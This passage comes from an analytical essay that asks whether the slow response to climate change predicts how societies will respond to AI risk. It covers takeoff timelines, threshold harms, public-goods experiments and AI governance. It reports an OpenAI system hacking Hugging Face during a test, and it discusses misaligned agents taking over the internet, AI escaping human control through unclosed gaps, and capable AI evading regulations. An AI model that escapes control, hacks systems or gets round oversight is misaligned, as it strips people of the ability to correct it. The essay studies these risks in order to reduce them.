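Newman raises the most serious objection to his own advice. Clean energy spread largely because it became cheaper than fossil fuels, which won over people who did not care about the climate, and he thinks safe AI is unlikely ever to have that advantage over unsafe AI. Carlsmith is a little more hopeful, because AI that ignores users' instructions is hard to sell, which gives companies a commercial reason to solve part of the problem. But they only need AI to behave well in tests and ordinary use to sell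 it, and the greatest danger may come in situations nobody tested. Newman also concedes in a footnote that partial success would be worthless against some extreme dangers, since delaying an apocalypse by a few years would not be good enough.

He lists several reasons why AI might be the easier problem. Safety measures would cost far less than rebuilding the world's energy supply. Red tape, which now mostly holds up clean energy projects, would slow dangerous AI instead. Many AI developers also openly admit the danger, whereas few people in the fossil fuel industry did for most of the history of climate policy. The last point is true, but these developers are still racing.

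Newman recommends studying other campaigns too, including the one to protect the ozone layer, which may be a better model. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy ozone, and governments agreed to binding cuts 13 years later. The first climate treaty also came 13 years after the Charney report, but it contained no binding cuts. A few companies made most of the chlorofluorocarbons, and they could develop substitutes to sell. There are also few leading AI developers, but they have no obvious substitute for their most capable models.

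In a long comment under the essay, a reader rejects climate activism altogether as a model. The reader says activists frightened people with false deadlines and cheered as Germany closed its nuclear plants, while officials made the real progress by quietly approving solar subsidies and letting markets do the rest. German history supports only part of this. In 2000 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed the law that subsidised solar power and agreed to phase out nuclear power, so the reader's good and bad examples both came from the same highly visible politics.

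*Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by someone who has spent most of their career on climate change, focuses on campaigners' mistakes. Many people came to see 1.5°C as a cliff edge, so when 2024 became the first full year above it, campaigners had to explain why the cause was not lost. For years they treated adaptation, or preparing for unavoidable warming, as a form of surrender. They also relied too much on facts and fear. The essay advises people working on AI safety to prepare for harm as well as try to prevent it, especially as more developers learn to build advanced AI, and to start from worries the public already has. It cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people were concerned about job losses and 27% about AI escaping human control.

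The essay also argues that people in AI should hesitate before treating China as a permanent adversary, because climate campaigners saw it as an obstacle and it became the world's largest builder of clean energy. This is sensible advice, but China built its solar industry mainly for profit and energy security, and similar motives could encourage it to race in AI.

Another lesson is that crises achieve less than campaigners hope. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the Pakistani floods of 2022 did not lead to changes anywhere near the scale of the problem. Drawing on the writer Roman Krznaric, the essay argues that rapid change also requires a movement that challenges people in power, and ideas ready to replace the old ones. It applies this to a recent incident in which an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many people called the incident a warning shot. Others pointed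 out that it was a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off, and the press moved on, which is close to what Carlsmith feared.

Some crises have changed energy policy quickly, though. The 1973 oil embargo started the American and Japanese solar programmes, and Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident. In both cases the crisis hurt the country whose government had to act, and hardly anyone disputed the cause. Neither was true of the floods in Pakistan, at least for the governments of the largest emitters. Whether an AI accident prompted action would depend partly on whom it hurt and how clear its cause was.

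### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI. In one, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, several kinds of harm from AI build up until society collapses. In another, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, AI replaces people throughout the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer serve human interests. Jedlička objects that both describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, particularly people fighting back.

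New technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He also thinks people could react before AI becomes very powerful, simply because they expect it to. He calls a reaction strong enough to redirect or stop AI development a "social singularity". A slow takeoff would give such opposition time to grow, and people who expect that time to be wasted tend to overlook this.

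Jedlička mentions climate change only once, when he cites fossil fuels as a technology whose risks people did not recognise until it was deeply entrenched. The example is broadly accurate, since most of the world's economy already ran on coal, oil and gas by 1979, but it counts against his optimism about resistance.

He also acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had only a brief effect. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments with AI-assisted security forces to be able to contain a revolt, and Jedlička concedes that he does not explain in much detail why they would be wrong. He warns that the societies we can study are the ones that survived their technologies, so their record may be too encouraging. He also accepts that people could lose control gradually for a long time before any unrest broke out.

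Much of the resistance in climate politics was to the remedy, which suggests a further problem for AI policy. In France, the "yellow vest" protests of 2018 forced the government to cancel a planned increase in fuel tax. Coal miners and oil workers have also often opposed climate policies, since they would lose their jobs soon while the benefits would arrive later and go mostly to other people. Jedlička foresees that workers and companies that depend on AI will similarly form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" to defend it. A longer takeoff would give both that bloc and its opponents more time to grow.

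He expects the outcome to vary by country, and thinks the European Union may be better than others at supporting people who lose their jobs. But a European backlash would do little to slow the leading AI developers, most of which are in the United States and China.

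## Which reading supports the slow-takeoff argument

The slow-takeoff argument depends on a premise about what societies do with long warnings, but writers on AI seldom say how strong that premise has to be. It could mean either of two things:

- Strong premise: societies do almost nothing useful with a long warning.
- Weak premise: societies respond to a long warning late, and do only part of what is needed.

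The argument follows easily from the strong premise that people waste whatever time they get, since it would then hardly matter whether takeoff lasts two years or thirty. Climate change is the usual example of a wasted warning, and the record up to 2009 fits the premise fairly well. The record up to 2026 is closer to a counterexample, because current policies have covered perhaps 47% of the distance to the 2°C target, and about 25% even with a low baseline.

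The weak premise is true of climate change whichever baseline one prefers, but it doesn't lead to the conclusion by itself, since a late and partial response might still be enough. To rule that out, someone making the argument has to add at least one further premise:

- Takeoff will be over before a response as slow as the climate one has had much effect.
- Doing part of what is needed will prevent little of the harm.

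Either addition is enough. Both are claims about AI, so details about carbon emissions can't establish them. The response to AI also might not get even as far as the climate response, which cheap solar panels helped a lot.

### Is there enough time?

The table divides three climate response lags, counted from the Charney report, by three possible lengths of takeoff. A figure of 5 means institutions would have to act five times as fast on AI as they did on climate change, and a figure below 1 means they could act more slowly than they did on climate change.

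| Climate milestone | Lag in years | 2-year takeoff | 10-year takeoff | 30-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First treaty (1992) | 13 | 6.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 36 | 18 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Lasting peak in global emissions (not yet reached) | more than 47 | more than 23 | more than 4.7 | more than 1.6 |

If governments responded to AI as slowly as they did to climate change, a ten-year takeoff would end before they had signed even a treaty without binding limits. A thirty-year takeoff would leave time for that treaty and for binding limits on some countries, but not for an agreement that covered nearly all of them.

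These figures count time from the start of takeoff. But people have been warning about AI for years, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is already 12 years old. If those 12 years count, a ten-year takeoff starting now would give institutions 22 years. They have not used the time very well. The European Union passed a general law on AI in 2024, but no treaty limits the development of the most capable systems. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has passed professional exams and reached other milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, but that none of them alone changed policy dramatically.

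How long takeoff will last is uncertain, but some evidence from 2026 points to the shorter end. The most detailed is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR unusual access. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the old pace, ten years of progress would take five. METR also estimated that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it found no bottleneck that would prevent more. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most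 informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates forward in response. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that by some point in 2027 a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a less than 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November, so their forecasts can change quickly.

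Other measures differ on how sharp the acceleration is. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) uses OpenAI's figures on how well its models predict unseen computer code. The models' errors have been shrinking about seven times faster since February 2026 than they did from 2022 through 2025. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had merely failed to scale up this kind of training for two years and then caught up all at once. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indexes of capability show no such break. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use longer outputs.

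Evidence also suggests that test results exaggerate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks with those in internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated tasks are 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Such weak judgment could slow AI research even if AI writes nearly all the code. Sarma and colleagues note that some experts expect bottlenecks like this to delay real superintelligence until a decade or more after AI can fully automate research.

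A thirty-year takeoff looks less likely than it did a year ago, but the evidence does not show whether two years or ten is the better estimate. Both are shorter than the time between the climate warnings and the first climate treaty. So if people respond to AI as slowly as they did to climate change, the weak premise would be enough for the takeoffs that now seem most plausible.

A year of delay may do less harm with AI than it did with climate change. CO2 emitted in 1990 is still warming the planet, so early delay was especially harmful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues that slowing AI in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too simple to learn much from. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, safety research is most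 valuable late in AI's development, and the years wasted earlier did less damage than the climate comparison suggests. Early delay still matters for laws and treaties, which governments need years to prepare.

People can also postpone the deadline. If governments agreed to slow AI development, they would have more time to do everything else, so an early, limited response could make a fuller one possible later.

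### When half a response prevents nothing

Suppose a full response to some danger would prevent all the harm, and people manage 47% of that response. If the harm is graded, so that every bit of prevention helps, they might prevent 47% of it. They would prevent more if the worst harm were prevented first, as with climate damage. For example, if damage grows with the square of the remaining danger, they prevent 1 − 0.53², or 72%. But if the harm has a threshold, so that only a response of at least 90% prevents any of it, responses of 47% and 89% both prevent nothing.

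Hardly anyone claims to know where such a threshold would be for AI, so the last two columns give the chance of avoiding disaster if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere within a range.

| Share of a full response | Graded harm: loss prevented | Threshold at 90%: loss prevented | Threshold between 0% and 100%: chance of escape | Threshold between 80% and 100%: chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
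| 47% | 47% | none | 47% | 0% |
| 85% | 85% | none | 85% | 25% |
| 95% | 95% | all | 95% | 75% |

If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere, half a response is worth as much on average as it would be if harm were graded, even though the result is all or nothing. The claim that a partial response would be useless therefore requires evidence that the threshold is high, not just that it exists.

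Many AI harms come in degrees. Better defences against fraud or hacking reduce losses even if they don't stop every attack, and helping some displaced workers is better than helping none. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster, but people could recover from it, and good security would reduce the damage. An engineered pandemic is harder to classify, because each safeguard stops some attempts but a single success could kill millions of people.

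Permanent loss of control over AI is the best candidate for threshold harm, because a capable enough system that escaped could stop people from correcting the mistake. Yampolskiy's view that an existential failure leaves no second chance implies a threshold. LeCun expects developers to fix problems as they appear, which in effect denies that there is one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train and inspect their systems, and on whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice, in which the chance of disaster is fixed. His view is compatible with a threshold whose location is unknown, since more care would then improve the odds.

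*Is AI safety the new climate change?*, an essay arguing that the two problems are increasingly alike, quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He says about 40 known measures, none of which seems very hard, would probably remove most of the risk from misaligned AI. Taking 19 of them would be a 47% response but might not remove 47% of the risk.

Suppose a misaligned system could escape through any of 40 gaps, each measure closes one gap, and the system has a 5% chance of finding each open gap. It escapes 87% of the time if all 40 are open and 66% of the time if 19 are closed. If a more capable system has a 50% chance of finding each open gap, closing 19 makes practically no difference, because 21 are still open. The numbers are invented, but they show how the same partial response could help against today's systems and fail against later ones.

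The essay also compares the point at which AI begins to improve itself with climate tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Scientists expect several climate tipping points at different temperatures, and many would take decades or centuries to play out. Avoiding half a degree of warming is therefore worthwhile even if the world has already passed one of them. Partial progress would not have the same value after AI crossed a single threshold beyond which people lost control for good.

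### Cooperation when nobody knows where the danger starts

In a 2008 laboratory experiment, Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested whether groups would pay to avert a shared disaster. They gave each of 180 students €40 and divided them into groups of six. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If a group raised €120, its members kept the rest of their money. Otherwise they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it all, depending on the group.

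If each member of a group paid €2 a round, the group would reach the target exactly and everyone would keep €20. No group reached it when the risk of loss was 10%, which was sensible, since players who paid nothing could expect to keep €36. One in ten succeeded when the risk was 50%. With a 90% risk, paying nothing was worth only €4 on average, yet just five of the ten groups reached the target, even though everybody knew what it was and could afford it.

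Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment, told IPS that the groups that failed could learn to do better by playing again. This is a reason for hope about repeated problems, but not about a disaster that happens only once.

In 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg changed the game and found that groups coped well with not knowing how bad the disaster would be, but very badly with not knowing what would trigger it. Their 2014 paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the amount of uncertainty. Groups of ten could buy up to 100 chips at €0.10 each and up to 100 more at €1 each. Every chip paid each player €0.05, but if the group bought too few, each player lost €15.

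When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, eight of the ten groups avoided disaster. Each player had to spend only about €6 to protect €15, and anyone who held back could cause disaster for the whole group. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, one more chip reduced the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point. That was worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 payment. The cheap chips soon ran out and the rest cost €1 each, so no player gained by buying another, even though it was worth €2 to the group.

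The same arithmetic gives a dividing line. Buying an expensive chip pays if:

€15 ÷ width of the range + €0.05 > €1

The range therefore has to be narrower than about 16 chips. Every group failed when it was 20 chips wide or more, but four groups in ten succeeded when it was 10 chips wide, from 145 to 155.

The uncertainty in Barrett and Dannenberg's game never changed, but a real warning might arrive partway through. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested this with 240 people in groups of six. Its game was like Milinski's but used Australian dollars, and players who missed the threshold lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups unexpectedly received better information about the threshold after the fifth round.

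| What the players knew about the threshold | Average raised | Groups that raised at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| It was $120 | $119 | 90% |
| It was between $0 and $240 | $101 | 30% |
| The same, then narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 40% |
| The same, then narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 70% |

A precise warning at half-time seems to have rescued many of these groups, while a vague one did little. With only ten groups of each kind, the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance, but the rise in contributions after the precise warning was statistically significant. Even so, only two of the ten groups given the precise warning raised the $132, or $22 per player, that would have made them completely safe.

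Warnings about AI are currently much vaguer than the ones that failed in these experiments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers compare how well their models predict text and use the results for shared safety standards. A common measure would help developers see how close they are to one another, but not at what level people lose control, and they don't even have agreed probabilities for where that level is. Groups in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* did particularly badly when they knew neither the threshold nor the probabilities of where it lay.

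Having few important players should help. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains that a large emitter such as China or the United States may gain by cutting emissions if it is confident that enough others will too, because its own cuts could prevent a catastrophe. Leading AI developers could also be in that position, since they are about as numerous as the players in these games. Talking also helps. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which three players in each group had to pay the maximum for three rounds while three others paid nothing. The groups usually stayed stuck in this pattern, but were much more likely to avoid disaster if players could make pledges, even non-binding ones. Rich players used the pledges to signal that they would make up for their missed payments.

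These experiments are a rough guide at best. Most of the players were students with small sums at stake, and none had voters or shareholders to answer to. They could also see what everyone else had paid, whereas AI developers can hide what they are doing. But AI may be easier in one respect, because people who caused a disaster could suffer from it soon. Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes a version of Milinski's game in which groups that reached the target earned a bonus. Most groups succeeded when the bonus came the next day, fewer did when they had to wait seven weeks, and none did when the money went into planting trees for future generations.

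### Could safer AI become the cheaper choice?

In all these games, players could protect themselves only by giving up money. If climate policy had kept requiring that sacrifice because solar power stayed expensive, projected warming would probably have fallen much less. A response to AI that had to rely on sacrifice throughout might achieve well under 47%.

Some evidence suggests that customers could choose safer AI on its merits. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small language model using people's ratings of its answers, a method that came partly out of safety research. People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger but had not had this training. Amodei calls competition between companies on safety a "race to the top", and his own company, Anthropic, which emphasises safety, is a partial example. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*,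 Karpf (2026) strongly criticises Amodei but accepts that Anthropic was winning the commercial race.

But customers can reward only the kind of safety they can see. The training method behind OpenAI's result also made ChatGPT possible, and ChatGPT's success drew far more money into the race to build powerful AI.

Solar power could also do some good without replacing every coal plant, because each panel displaces a little coal. But a thousand safe AI systems might not protect people from one unsafe system more capable than all of them. If loss of control has a threshold, nearly every leading developer would have to choose safe AI, not just most customers.

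Governments could help by making unsafe AI more expensive. Britain's carbon price made many coal plants more expensive to run than gas plants, and strict liability for damage could similarly raise costs for reckless AI developers. Liability would work best for harms small enough for the company to pay for. It would work less well for a global catastrophe, because no company could pay the compensation and there might be no survivors to sue.

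Shlegeris's list suggests that making AI safe might take fairly little money and effort, less than fixing climate change would. But safety measures would still be a net expense, so they would not spread by themselves the way solar panels now do. Developers in a close race may skip even inexpensive measures if they take time.

### Is AI easier to govern?

Billions of people emit CO2, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI. Their supply chain is also very narrow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines TSMC needs to produce them. Governments have never had comparable control over coal, which dozens of countries can dig up themselves.

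Feedback can be quicker too. METR published an investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in late August 2026, and by mid-September Amodei had called for a slowdown and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. METR's assessment of Anthropic followed in early November. These steps took months, whereas the first climate treaty took 13 years. But they are voluntary so far, and Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself. The companies are competing for customers and investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for the slowdown.

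The next steps in Amodei's plan are harder. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, but he expects some of this to be legally difficult without government support. Competition law, for example, generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Democracies would then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, and both sides would need a way to verify compliance.

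Climate policy's clearest advantage over AI policy is verification. Scientists can measure CO2 in the air from a mountain in Hawaii, and they can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use without asking its leaders. Much of the important evidence about AI is inside private companies, as Anthropic's redactions show. Chip controls may also become less effective as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz thinks more efficient use of computing power explains a large part of the recent acceleration.

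Software is also much easier to steal than a power station. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained an AI researcher better than any human in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A single theft could undo much of the benefit of having few developers.

Governments could probably control AI faster than they controlled emissions if they decided to, because they would have to deal with far fewer companies. It is less clear whether the controls would hold. Companies look for ways around regulations, and a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike emissions, might do so too.

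### How much can one case show?

Even a perfect account of the climate response would be only one example. Suppose someone has no idea what share of long warnings societies waste, and so considers every share from 0% to 100% equally likely. If they then learn that one randomly chosen warning was wasted, their best estimate rises from 50% to 67%, but the true share could still easily be anywhere from about 22% to 97%. If they count the warning as half wasted, which is closer to the truth for climate change, their estimate stays at 50%.

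People also cite climate change because it went badly and everyone has heard of it, so it is not a random example. Responses to other warnings varied. Doctors warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, but the United States began to phase it out only in the 1970s, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021. Programmers warned for years that many computers would misread the year 2000, and companies and governments fixed most of the important systems in time. But they had a fixed deadline, and each organisation that ignored the problem risked its own computers failing.

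A better test would be to choose a set of long warnings by a fixed rule, before looking at how any of them turned out. Most writers who use climate change to predict the response to AI have not tried this.
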